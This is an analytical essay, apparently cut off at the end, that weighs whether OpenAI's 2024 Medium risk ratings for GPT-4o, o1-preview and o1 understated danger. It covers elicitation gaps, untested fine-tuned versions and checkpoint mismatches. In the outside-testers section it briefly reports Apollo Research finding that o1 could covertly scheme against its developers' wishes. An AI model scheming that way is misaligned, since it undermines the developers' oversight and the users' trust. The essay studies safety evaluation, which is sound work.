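# Did OpenAI's 2024 Medium risk ratings for GPT-4o and o1 understate the risk?

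## How OpenAI rated its models in 2024

In 2024 OpenAI released several language models and rated them for catastrophic risk. The ratings of three are disputed: GPT-4o, which works with text, images and sound; o1-preview, an early version of a model that reasons at length before it answers; and o1, the finished model. All three were rated Medium overall, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI's rules barred the public release of a model rated High until safeguards had brought its risk below that level. Critics argued that the tests had not brought out everything the models could do, and that nobody could tell how far below High they were.

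### The Preparedness Framework

The scale and rules for all of OpenAI's 2024 ratings come from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, a policy for tracking and containing catastrophic risks from its models. A second version replaced it in 2025, starting with the release described in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or kill or severely harm many people. It tracked these risks in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Model autonomy covers a model's ability to carry out long tasks unaided, up to copying itself onto other computers or doing AI research.

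OpenAI gives each model two ratings in each category. The pre-mitigation rating is for a research version that lacks the released product's safety training and so does not refuse dangerous requests. The post-mitigation rating is for the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI may release a model only if its post-mitigation rating is Medium or below, and may continue developing it only if that rating is High or below.

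If the pre-mitigation version reaches High in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must strengthen its security to prevent theft of the model and delay release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium. OpenAI mentioned restricting a model to trusted customers as one safeguard that might be enough.

Unlike the step from Medium to High, the step from Low to Medium could not have stopped a launch. A commentary on the GPT-4o ratings, also titled *GPT-4o system card*, called the High thresholds "alarmingly high" and said the Medium ones "don't matter at all". The second claim is a fair reading of the release rule, but it goes a little too far in practice, because OpenAI cited o1's Medium ratings for CBRN and persuasion as its reason for monitoring misuse more closely in those areas.

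For CBRN, the rating depends mainly on who the model helps. A model is Low if it is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. It is Medium if it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to experts, making them better able to create a known threat. OpenAI regarded this risk as limited because such experts know a great deal without the model. A model is High if it gives the same help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat.

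In cybersecurity, a model rates Medium if it saves attackers enough time to make them much more productive, for example by a factor of two or more, at tasks such as turning a known flaw into a working attack or moving through a network towards a target. It rates High if, without human intervention, it can either use tools to find and develop valuable exploits against well-defended systems or carry out a whole operation when given a detailed strategy.

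The Medium threshold for model autonomy is fairly low, and a model can again reach it in either of two ways. One is to reliably chain together varied actions and acquire resources, such as by renting a server or completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. The other is to complete well-specified programming tasks on a small or artificial code base, with basic supporting software. To reach High, a model must do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on code that a company actually uses, and the work must amount to a significant step towards a model improving itself.

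OpenAI graded the fourth category, persuasion, against human writing and conversation. The definitions in all four categories describe real-world events that a laboratory can seldom stage. For example, no company will test a model by asking undergraduates to make a pathogen. A rating therefore always involves an inference from a safer test to the event in the definition, and OpenAI wrote in the framework that its levels were "speculative" and open to revision.

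### From test results to a rating

OpenAI reports its ratings in system cards, documents that accompany a model and describe its tests and safeguards. For each rating, the company's Preparedness team runs evaluations during training and a final round before launch. The framework committed the team to testing the "worst known case", a version of the model adapted to the danger being tested.

Adaptation matters because a capable model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as a lack of tools. Testers therefore try to get a model to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. OpenAI listed custom training, prompting and scaffolding among its methods. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. In the hacking tests for OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating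 system made for security testing, and could use them for up to 30 rounds in each attempt.

Some evaluations score the model by itself, and others measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources. OpenAI ran an uplift trial on GPT-4o. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with the help of the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version trained to answer without refusing. The CBRN definitions are about uplift, so a trial with people comes closer to them than a model's own score on a multiple-choice test. However, the trial tested written answers rather than the weapon-making that the definitions concern.

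What happens to the results is the subject of a short passage in the first *OpenAI o1 System Card*, which OpenAI (2024) published in September for o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. The procedure has these steps:

1. The Preparedness team uses certain evaluations as "indicators", which map a result to a possible risk level.
2. If a result meets an indicator's threshold, or seems to be approaching it, the Safety Advisory Group analyses the data further. This is an internal body with members from across the company.
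3. The group determines a level for each category.
4. The highest level in any category becomes the model's overall rating.

A result over the threshold leads to a closer look, and people then decide the rating without using a formula. For o1-preview, they concluded that the model could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat, which met the definition of Medium. They did not rate it High because they reasoned that a non-expert would also need hands-on laboratory skills, and that the model could not replace these.

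The documents differ slightly on who makes the final decision. Under the framework, the group only recommends. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision. Leadership may also decide without the group. The GPT-4o card likewise reports what the group "recommended", whereas in the o1 cards the group itself "classified" the models. Either way, OpenAI rated its own models, though it promised in the framework that independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations, at intervals set by the group or when the company's leadership or board asked.

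How much trust a rating deserves also depends on the threshold margin, which is the distance between a model's measured ability and the level that would trigger a higher rating. A smaller margin leaves less room for measurement error. Suppose a lorry driver comes to a bridge with a clearance of 4 metres. If he has measured the height of his load at 3 metres, he can drive on, even if his tape measure is inaccurate. If he has measured it at 3.9 metres, an error of 20 centimetres could mean that the load hits the bridge.

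Let *m* be the ability that a test measures and *T* the threshold for High, on the same scale. If better elicitation would add *e* to the score, the model's real ability is *m* + *e*, and it stays below High only if *e* is smaller than the margin, *T* − *m*. OpenAI did not claim that *e* was zero. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a second *OpenAI o1 System Card*, this one for o1, which described its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential risks" and named further fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds among the things that might bring out more ability. *T* is harder to determine, because a test yields a percentage and somebody has to decide which percentage corresponds to a student who can make a weapon.

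### The three scorecards

| Category | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Low |
| **Overall** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

OpenAI published its ratings for GPT-4o in stages. When it released the model in May 2024, it said only that GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any category. In late July it added a short section to the model's web page giving an overall rating of Medium, both before and after mitigation. A critic objected in a post titled *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* that the company had not given the rating it had promised for every category and had published nothing on how it tested the model. The system card of 8 August gave a rating for each category and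 a set of results. The critic welcomed it in an update but said it gave little detail about the evaluations.

GPT-4o and o1-preview were both rated Medium overall, but for different reasons. GPT-4o was rated Medium only because of persuasion, where OpenAI judged that its text "marginally" crossed the threshold from Low and that its voice mode stayed at Low. Five weeks later, OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN as well as persuasion. The next CBRN level, High, would mean that the model could help people with basic training create a CBRN threat. A critic who thinks GPT-4o's overall rating was too low has to argue that at least one category should have been High, and OpenAI rated three of the four Low, two levels below that.

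The CBRN row also covers less than its name implies. The entries for GPT-4o and o1-preview are based on biological threats. For o1, OpenAI added tests for chemical weapons. It assessed radiological and nuclear weapons separately and rated the released model Low for them. It added that it had used no classified information, which limited what it could test.

For both o1-preview and o1, the Safety Advisory Group set the post-mitigation ratings equal to the pre-mitigation ones, in OpenAI's words "to err on the side of caution". OpenAI did not lower the ratings in these scorecards to account for the models' refusals or its own monitoring, so the dispute over the o1 ratings is much more about what the models could do than about how well the safeguards worked.

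### Two meanings of "understated"

Someone who says that OpenAI understated the risk may mean that a rating was wrong because the model's true risk was above Medium. This would be true if, for example, o1-preview, which OpenAI rated Medium, could with good elicitation have enabled a student with one biology course to make a weapon. A critic who makes this claim needs positive evidence that the model had such an ability.

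A critic may instead argue that a rating was unsupported, meaning that the published evidence did not show that the model fell below the threshold for High. This is easier to establish, because the critic only has to show that a model that met the definition of High could have produced the same test results. It does not show whether the rated model met that definition.

Whether OpenAI's ratings were correct is a separate question from whether it had enough evidence for them. Later proof that o1-preview could not help novices would show that its rating was not wrong, but OpenAI's evidence at the time could still have been inadequate. A careful evaluation can also produce a wrong rating if it misses an ability that nobody at the time knew how to bring out. Outsiders can judge only the evidence that OpenAI published, and its staff may have had better grounds for the ratings in results it did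 not release.

If OpenAI should have rated a model Medium for cybersecurity or autonomy instead of Low, the scorecard was wrong, which would be evidence about the quality of the testing. But the overall rating would still have been Medium, and OpenAI could still have released the model. Only a true level of High in at least one category would have changed what OpenAI was allowed to do.

How serious the criticism of OpenAI's evidence is depends on what one expects of the framework. Its central thesis is that safety requires "science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed", which need evidence as well as a correct result. The release rule is looser. It depends on a model's score but sets no standard for how sure OpenAI must be of that score, so the company could follow the rule even if its tests did not establish the model's true risk level.

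## What OpenAI, its critics and outside testers each claim

All sides accept that the 2024 tests did not bring out the models' full abilities, but they disagree about whether such tests could still justify a rating below High.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI gave its reasons in the system cards, most fully in the one for o1. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. The tests covered many routes to a catastrophe.
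2. They included versions of the model without safety training.
3. OpenAI tried custom training, scaffolds and prompts to bring out more ability.
4. Outside experts took part, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results.
5. OpenAI would monitor the models after release for dangers that the tests had missed.

The range of tests matters because a model that doesn't help with one route to a catastrophe may help with another. For chemical and biological weapons alone, OpenAI ran ten evaluations on o1. Some covered the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the agent. Others required the model to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, order DNA through a web browser, or help specialists design a new weapon. For cybersecurity, the company used more than a hundred challenges from hacking competitions, from high-school to professional level.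 The autonomy tests included questions from OpenAI's own job interviews and 75 machine-learning competitions.

OpenAI also tried to draw out the models' full abilities. In the hacking tests, it let o1 make 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, twice as many rounds as GPT-4o had. For web tasks, it used browsing software from Ranger, a testing company. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, helped write the questions on biological threats.

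*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how AI companies report their safety tests and found OpenAI's reporting on o1 the most transparent, because it gave results both with and without safety training. Results without safety training are needed to judge how much risk would follow if the safeguards failed. This finding is about disclosure, and it leaves open whether the results captured the model's full ability.

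OpenAI also said it was being cautious by giving the released models the same ratings as the versions without safety training. This policy avoids relying on safeguards that users later get around, but if the pre-mitigation rating was too low, the released model's rating was too low as well. OpenAI also did not apply the policy to every risk. It rated the released o1 Low for radiological and nuclear weapons after the model refused every request that had led to a Medium or High rating in its expert trials.

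The best argument for OpenAI is that no test can prove a model lacks an ability under every prompt and tool that anyone will ever devise. A company that had to wait for such proof could never release anything, so it has to make a reasonable judgement after a wide search. For biological weapons, OpenAI could also point out that a novice would need laboratory skills that a chatbot cannot supply.

### The critics' claims

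Luca Righetti made one of the more modest criticisms in October 2024, limited to o1-preview's CBRN rating. He wrote in a personal capacity, but worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of the tests he discussed. The High threshold concerns help for novices, who mostly lack laboratory skill. OpenAI had no results from people doing laboratory work, so it relied instead on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that these tests would support the Medium rating only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and o1-preview clearly failed them. He did not find that they met this standard. He concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview was High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either.

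Righetti did not claim that the model was dangerous. He praised OpenAI's Preparedness team for publishing enough to let him check its reasoning, when other companies published much less. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar criticism of the whole industry. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he recalled writing that the companies' reports did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities.

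Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a stronger claim in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He argued that companies are "underestimating the risks their models could pose" if they do not test versions trained further on a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon, to find out how good at it the model can become. He called OpenAI's commitment to this kind of testing "truly laudable" and wrote that no other company had made it, but he found only limited evidence that OpenAI was keeping it.

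Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, agreed in a comment on Adler's post. He recalled saying at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of them. A low score can reassure people who would otherwise have stayed careful, even if the testers did little to bring out the model's full abilities. Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because users keep building better scaffolds. The reply was that companies sometimes already have specialised versions of their own and do not seem to test those either.

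Adler's conclusion needs qualifying. A company that doesn't test the strongest version of its model will tend to underestimate the risk, though perhaps only slightly. A Medium rating is wrong only if special training would have raised the model to High. The danger also depends on who could do that training. Customers have only the access that OpenAI allows them, whereas someone who stole the model could train it on anything.

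Such tests are also expensive. The Decoder, summarising a *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's later model o3, said they require custom datasets, fine-tuning and external experts. According to Outsource Accelerator, OpenAI responded to that report by saying that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought o1's scores on many of the tests were so unreasonably poor that he would not take the tests seriously. He also complained that OpenAI might not have tested the model it released. OpenAI said that it had tested a near-final version built on the same base model, and that the later changes were too small to alter the findings.

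Righetti and Adler found separate faults, and OpenAI could have corrected one without the other. Fine-tuning o1-preview would not have made a multiple-choice test a better guide to laboratory work, and even a perfect laboratory trial could have given too low a result if OpenAI had run it on a weaker version of the model. Neither argument requires that any 2024 model was actually High risk.

### What the outside testers would and would not say

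The outside testers reported what they had measured and gave no verdict on OpenAI's ratings. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), tested a version of o1 on biology, cybersecurity and software development before its release. They first ran trial versions of the tests and corrected prompts and software that were limiting the model's performance. They then ran the full set, fixed more faults and ran everything again. They still called the results partial and preliminary. They made no claims about other versions of o1 and warned readers not to treat the findings as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

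The institutes had several reasons to think that o1 could do better than it had in their tests. The version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They had limited time with it, and they expected users to find ways to improve its performance. They also spent far less on each task than a person would have cost, so someone with a larger budget could have paid for more attempts.

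The error bars in their report do not cover these possibilities. The institutes calculated the error bars by dividing the standard deviation of a model's scores across *N* tasks by the square root of *N* − 1. This measures how far the average might move with a different selection of tasks. As the institutes pointed out, the error bars do not measure how far the score might rise with better software around the model, so a very precise score can still be well below what the model can do.

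METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, was more explicit that its tests did not establish an upper limit on the models' capabilities. In those tests o1-preview did not exceed the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound" o1-preview's capabilities. It described its efforts to draw out GPT-4o's capabilities as limited. METR did not consider its o1 result a good upper bound either, partly because the model's score had risen significantly once METR adapted the scaffold, the software that lets the model act as an agent. OpenAI included that warning in its system card.

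Apollo Research, which studies the risk of deceptive AI systems, tested whether o1 could scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal against the wishes of its developers or users. It found that o1 could do so in a basic way. Apollo thought this scheming was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, because o1 did not seem capable enough when acting on its own. But it presented this as a subjective view and noted that its tests were not designed to assess that risk directly.

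### The argument that tests overstate the danger

A good score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR designed the tasks it gave GPT-4o to be easier than real cybercrime, self-replication or the automation of AI research, and it warned that a model could match humans on them without being dangerous. OpenAI similarly noted that its interview questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes a month to more than a year. The American and British institutes observed that the size and likelihood of a risk also depend on factors outside their tests. For example, an attacker needs materials, money and time as well as a capable model.

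To account for this in the earlier notation, let *d* be the ability lost between the test and the real world, where tasks are longer and messier. The model is below High if its measured ability *m*, plus the missed ability *e*, minus *d*, is less than the threshold *T*.

Adler argues that *e* may be large, while a sceptic would argue that *d* may be large. If *d* is larger than *e*, the tests made the model look more capable than it was, and OpenAI's rating could be right even though its elicitation was poor. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a high test score that o1 was dangerous, but a weaker one to Righetti, because *d* is at least as hard to measure as *e*, and a rating that depends on an unmeasured *d* still lacks published support.

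### Why a lower bound is not enough

OpenAI called its results a lower bound on what its models could do, which is true of capability tests in general. If a model solves a problem, it has the ability to solve it, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have used the wrong prompt.

Leaving *d* aside, a test result of *m* shows that the model's real ability is at least *m*. A rating below High is a claim that this ability is less than *T*, which the test result alone doesn't establish, even if *m* is far below *T*. OpenAI also needs to show that even the largest plausible *e* is smaller than the gap between *m* and *T*.

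A Medium rating therefore means that the model has reached the Medium threshold but not the High one. A lower bound on the model's capability can prove the first part, and OpenAI's finding that o1 could help experts plan a known biological threat is evidence of this kind. Proving the second part requires an upper bound. The Low ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy also depend on an upper bound, one below the Medium threshold.

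OpenAI acknowledged that its tests might fall short. It said that better prompts, training and scaffolds might reveal more ability, that using a model for weeks or months might affect people in ways a short trial would miss, and that only some kinds of task can be graded. It concluded that gradual release and monitoring were important for understanding what the models could do. It did not estimate how much ability the tests might have missed.

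### When failing a test is good evidence

Some failures do support an upper bound on what a model can do. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says AI companies implicitly rely on low scores to justify safety. The reasoning is that a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone create a bioweapon. Righetti's two conditions for such reasoning are that the test is clearly easier than the real task and that the model clearly fails it. If everyone who can do the real task can also pass the test, a model that cannot pass the test cannot do the real task.

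A low score can rule out a dangerous ability only if the real task requires the skill that the test measures. Someone who can't light an oven can't bake a loaf in it, but someone who fails a food chemistry exam may still be a good baker, as many good bakers would fail it. A low score on a hard test can therefore be almost worthless as evidence of safety.

A rule-out test leaves *e* uncertain, so the model must fail by a margin that better elicitation is unlikely to close. If beginners score 80 per cent on an easy test and a model scores 5 per cent, a better prompt is unlikely to make up the difference. If the model scores 70 per cent, a small improvement might be enough.

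Transformer explains that when a model passes a rule-out test, the company can no longer use that test as evidence of safety and has to find other evidence, but the result does not show that the model is dangerous.

The two conditions also limit how much the number of tests strengthens OpenAI's case. There are several ways to make a weapon, and a model's failure on a test rules out only those that require the skill being tested. Righetti noted, for instance, that some CBRN threats do not involve molecular cloning, the subject of one of the three tests he examined. To rule out High, OpenAI would need a clear failure at some necessary step on every plausible route to a weapon. The definition of High in CBRN also concerns a person working with the model. A novice who splits a problem into parts and checks the model's answers might solve it with a model that fails when tested alone.

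### Whether expert judgement can supply the upper bound

OpenAI based its ratings on human judgement as well as scores, and that judgement could in principle provide the missing upper bound. OpenAI tries to provide one with its argument about laboratory skills. If no written advice can make up for a lack of practical skill, o1 could become much better at answering questions and still not reach High.

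But a model would meet the definition if it helped a novice enough to succeed, even if the novice still did the physical work. Good coaching might improve a beginner's technique. Testing this requires watching beginners work in a laboratory with the model's help. OpenAI was developing laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released o1-preview, but it had no results to report, so its claim about novices was a plausible but untested prediction.

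Experts can also estimate how much ability a set of tests has missed. Righetti gave the example of Anthropic, another AI company, whose model Claude 3 had not triggered any of the company's hard CBRN tests. Anthropic still estimated a 30 per cent chance that the model would trigger at least one within three months. OpenAI published no comparable forecast for o1-preview. METR later took a similar approach with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and used experience with earlier systems to try to set an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months. Outsiders can examine the reasons for such forecasts, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

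Testers can make the judgement easier by giving themselves an advantage over likely attackers. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, for harmful uses to see whether it could reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. If a version that experts have trained to be dangerous falls well short of High, an attacker with less skill and money will probably fall short too.

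Expert judgement can therefore compensate for the tests' limits if the experts explain how much ability they think the tests missed, and why. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate is careful or just hopeful.

By 2025, OpenAI was treating this kind of doubt more cautiously. It classed ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High in biology. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, took this to mean that OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. If such a risk is enough for a High rating, a company has to show that the risk is small before it can rate a model Medium. Righetti had looked for such evidence in the tests of o1-preview and had not found it.

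### Whether monitoring can make up for missed ability

Monitoring has a clear advantage over testing in scale. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz, argues that no small team, however skilled, can draw out a model's full capabilities the way internet users will after release. By watching what users achieve, OpenAI can learn how much its tests missed and act on any misuse it finds.

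But this information comes too late for the rating, because monitoring after release can only show that OpenAI should have held the model back. A late correction is good enough for some harms, but it may not be for a biological weapon, because the first person to discover that a model can help novices make one may be a novice trying to do so.

OpenAI could instead argue that monitoring is a safeguard because it can stop misuse whatever the model is able to do. That is a reasonable argument for a lower post-mitigation rating, but it doesn't affect the pre-mitigation rating, which at High would have obliged OpenAI to strengthen its security against theft. Monitoring customers also cannot stop a thief from running a stolen copy or address risks that arise before the model has any customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that developing powerful models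 and using them inside a company can endanger the public, and it recommends earlier testing and better forecasts of models' capabilities.

OpenAI monitored o1 more closely for CBRN and persuasion risks, which it had rated Medium, but reported no similar increase for cybersecurity or autonomy, which it had rated Low. If the tests understated o1's hacking ability, the resulting Low rating gave OpenAI less reason to look for the misuse that would have revealed the error.

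Mowshowitz proposed allowing for missed ability by setting thresholds on the assumption that other people will get more out of a model than its testers did. In the notation above, a company would treat a model as High once *m* reached *T* minus the largest plausible *e*. OpenAI's procedure partly allows for missed ability, because the Safety Advisory Group looks more closely when a result seems to be approaching an indicator's threshold. But a closer look does not commit the group to a higher rating, and it protects against missed ability only if it starts early enough to cover the largest plausible *e*.

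## Whether the strongest versions of the models were tested

How much of a model's ability a test misses depends partly on which version is tested. A helpful-only model, a research version without safety training, will help with dangerous tasks. Task-specific fine-tuning, which is further training on the dangerous task itself, may also make a model better at the task. For example, a helpful-only model will give its best guess about why a virus culture has died, but a version trained on hundreds of solved laboratory problems may well give a better one.

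### What OpenAI promised to test

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test models without safeguards for the pre-mitigation rating. It would test base models with carefully written prompts, as well as "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". A misuse vector is one way of doing harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network, so the promise implied several specialised versions of each model. OpenAI would then run the same evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place.

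The phrase "worst known case" limits this promise to the best elicitation methods OpenAI knew, which may fall short of the best that anyone could devise. That doesn't excuse leaving out fine-tuning, because OpenAI named it in the framework as something that might bring out more ability. OpenAI promised tailored prompts only "wherever appropriate" but put no such condition on the fine-tuned versions.

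OpenAI also committed to repeating the evaluations before, during and after training, whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. By this standard, tests of a fine-tuned GPT-4o were a poor substitute for tests of a fine-tuned o1. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 had been trained to reason at length before answering, and further training might have affected the two models differently.

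In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and uses it to forecast that a model still in training will reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI therefore recognised in 2023 that better prompting could change its forecast of a model's risk.

### What it reported testing

OpenAI's wording was softer a year later. In the o1 card, OpenAI said that it "aim[ed]" to test the worst known case and had tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant". Custom training could mean training on a dangerous task, as the framework required. It could also mean just making a helpful-only model, since OpenAI said its pre-mitigation models were trained differently from the released ones. In that case, OpenAI could have used custom training in all its tests without ever producing a version specialised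 in virology or hacking.

The research version of GPT-4o in the biological uplift trial had the second kind of training, which taught it to answer without refusing. The best evidence of the first kind also concerns GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in early 2025, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. The *Financial Times* report that The Decoder was summarising went further, saying OpenAI had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models.

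If that is correct, OpenAI kept its promise for part of one category on GPT-4o and did not keep it for o1. For safety, o1 needed the more thorough test, because OpenAI rated it Medium for CBRN, closer to the High threshold than GPT-4o, which it rated Low. OpenAI may have run tests on o1 that it never published, but outsiders cannot give it credit for those.

OpenAI reported o1's hacking test scores for the post-mitigation version, which had safety training. A refusal in such a test lowers the score just as a lack of skill does. Refusals were probably not the main problem here, since OpenAI said that o1 started sensibly but then carried out its ideas badly or missed a key insight. Training on hacking challenges might reduce these weaknesses, so testing a version specialised in hacking would have been more informative.

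### Adler's argument and OpenAI's reply

Steven Adler argues that companies should fear a different model from the one they test. Someone determined to make a weapon, with the means to train a model, would train it to help make one.

Adler wanted every leading company to test task-specific versions. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he also argued that companies unwilling or unable to do so could still make "many middle-ground improvements". Cost is a weaker excuse for a company that already has a specialised version for its own use, because it has paid for the training and only has to run the test.

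In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo described how the weaker tests became normal. He recalled that when he argued in 2022 that the tests had to include fine-tuning, everyone agreed that they eventually would, but that simpler methods would do for now. Nearly three years later, he was "a bit surprised and sad" that the tests still did not include it.

His recollection fits the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute found that none of them had reported fine-tuning a model for a dangerous domain or task. OpenAI (in its system card for o3 and o4-mini) and Anthropic reported testing helpful-only models. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither fine-tuned nor helpful-only versions. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests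 at all.

OpenAI responded in the *Financial Times* report of April 2025. According to The Decoder, the company said that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and is open about its methods. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The institute's comparison supports the first part of this answer, since OpenAI's competitors were doing no more. But the answer doesn't address Adler's complaint. OpenAI had set this standard for itself in 2023, and whether it met that standard doesn't depend on whether the industry had a rule.

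OpenAI removed the standard within days of giving that reply, when it published a new version of the framework in mid-April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported Adler's objection that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the new version does not discuss the details of the capability tests, which leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

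This change does not affect OpenAI's obligations in 2024, when the old promise still applied. It is also poor evidence that OpenAI had broken the promise, because a company may drop an expensive test after learning little from it.

Another passage in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* makes the missing tests look more serious. The company wrote that until then its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. A company that relies on its model being too weak to cause a catastrophe needs to know how weak the model would still be after training for harm. If it relied on strong safeguards instead, it could tolerate some doubt about what the model could do without them.

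Lack of time may be one reason OpenAI did not do more. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated the *Financial Times* finding that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The Decoder contrasted six months for GPT-4 with days for o3. Neither comparison covers the 2024 models. For o1, outside red teamers, experts who search a model for dangers, had roughly two months, from October to early December 2024, but OpenAI gave them only unfinished versions of the model.

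David Robinson helped draft the framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. After resigning in 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's role gives his view some weight, but it is a judgement about the company's culture and does not show that OpenAI cut short any test of o1.

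### The o1 that OpenAI tested and the o1 that it released

OpenAI also ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on slightly different versions of o1 from the one its customers received. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and the tests described in the December card used several of them.

| Tests of o1 | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and other safety tests | Release of 5 December 2024 |
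| Preparedness tests and external red teaming | Near-final checkpoint |
| METR's autonomy tests | Earlier checkpoint |

OpenAI changed o1 between the near-final checkpoint and the release, including by improving how well it followed instructions and formats, but judged the changes too small to matter. A former technical employee quoted by the *Financial Times* called testing checkpoints bad practice. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

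OpenAI's judgement is believable for a written biology quiz, because two versions built on the same base model know much the same facts. It is harder to accept for tests that require using tools over many steps, where one badly formatted command can ruin an attempt. The American and British institutes had seen such problems in the version of o1 they tested.

OpenAI's own hacking results add to the doubt. The near-final o1 solved 13 per cent of college-level challenges, while the older o1-preview had solved 25 per cent. OpenAI attributed o1's weaker results largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The company improved o1's instruction following before release but did not repeat the Preparedness tests on the improved model.

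This probably didn't cause a very large error. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity despite its higher score, so if the released o1 only caught up with o1-preview, OpenAI would have rated it Low again by the same reasoning. The released o1 might have surpassed o1-preview if it combined the improved instruction-following with stronger reasoning. OpenAI could have found out with fairly little effort by repeating a sample of the tool-using tests on the released model.

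Zvi Mowshowitz titled his post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* because of this mismatch. The title exaggerates, since OpenAI did run its refusal and jailbreak tests on the released model, but it is fair for the tests that determined the ratings. Mowshowitz worried more about later models. He feared that a company working this way could test one version, make a few modest adjustments, and release a model that was High in cybersecurity or autonomy without realising it. He also assumed that METR had tested the finished o1, but it had an earlier checkpoint, so METR's results may understate the released model's capabilities too.

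On the same day, OpenAI launched o1 pro, a stronger form of the model that uses more computing power to think for longer about each problem. OpenAI listed two checkpoints of o1 as tested in December, and neither was o1 pro. METR did not test it either. Extra thinking time is one of the simplest ways to get more out of a reasoning model, and OpenAI was already selling it, so o1 pro was a known stronger case in the plain sense of the framework's phrase. Allowing the ordinary o1 several attempts at each hacking challenge may have partly made up the difference, because both methods use more computing power on a problem. However, repeated short attempts are a poor substitute for one long line of reasoning when a task has many steps that depend on each other.

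By November 2026 OpenAI had agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR had much less access when it tested o1, and did not even know the format in which OpenAI had trained the model to use tools. But the new assessments start with alignment and safeguards, so they may not soon produce the tests of specialised models that Adler asked for.

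### How much ability better elicitation adds

How serious these gaps are depends on how much better a stronger version would have performed. A good deal of evidence about this existed before OpenAI rated any of the three models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed published results on five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and generating extra training data.

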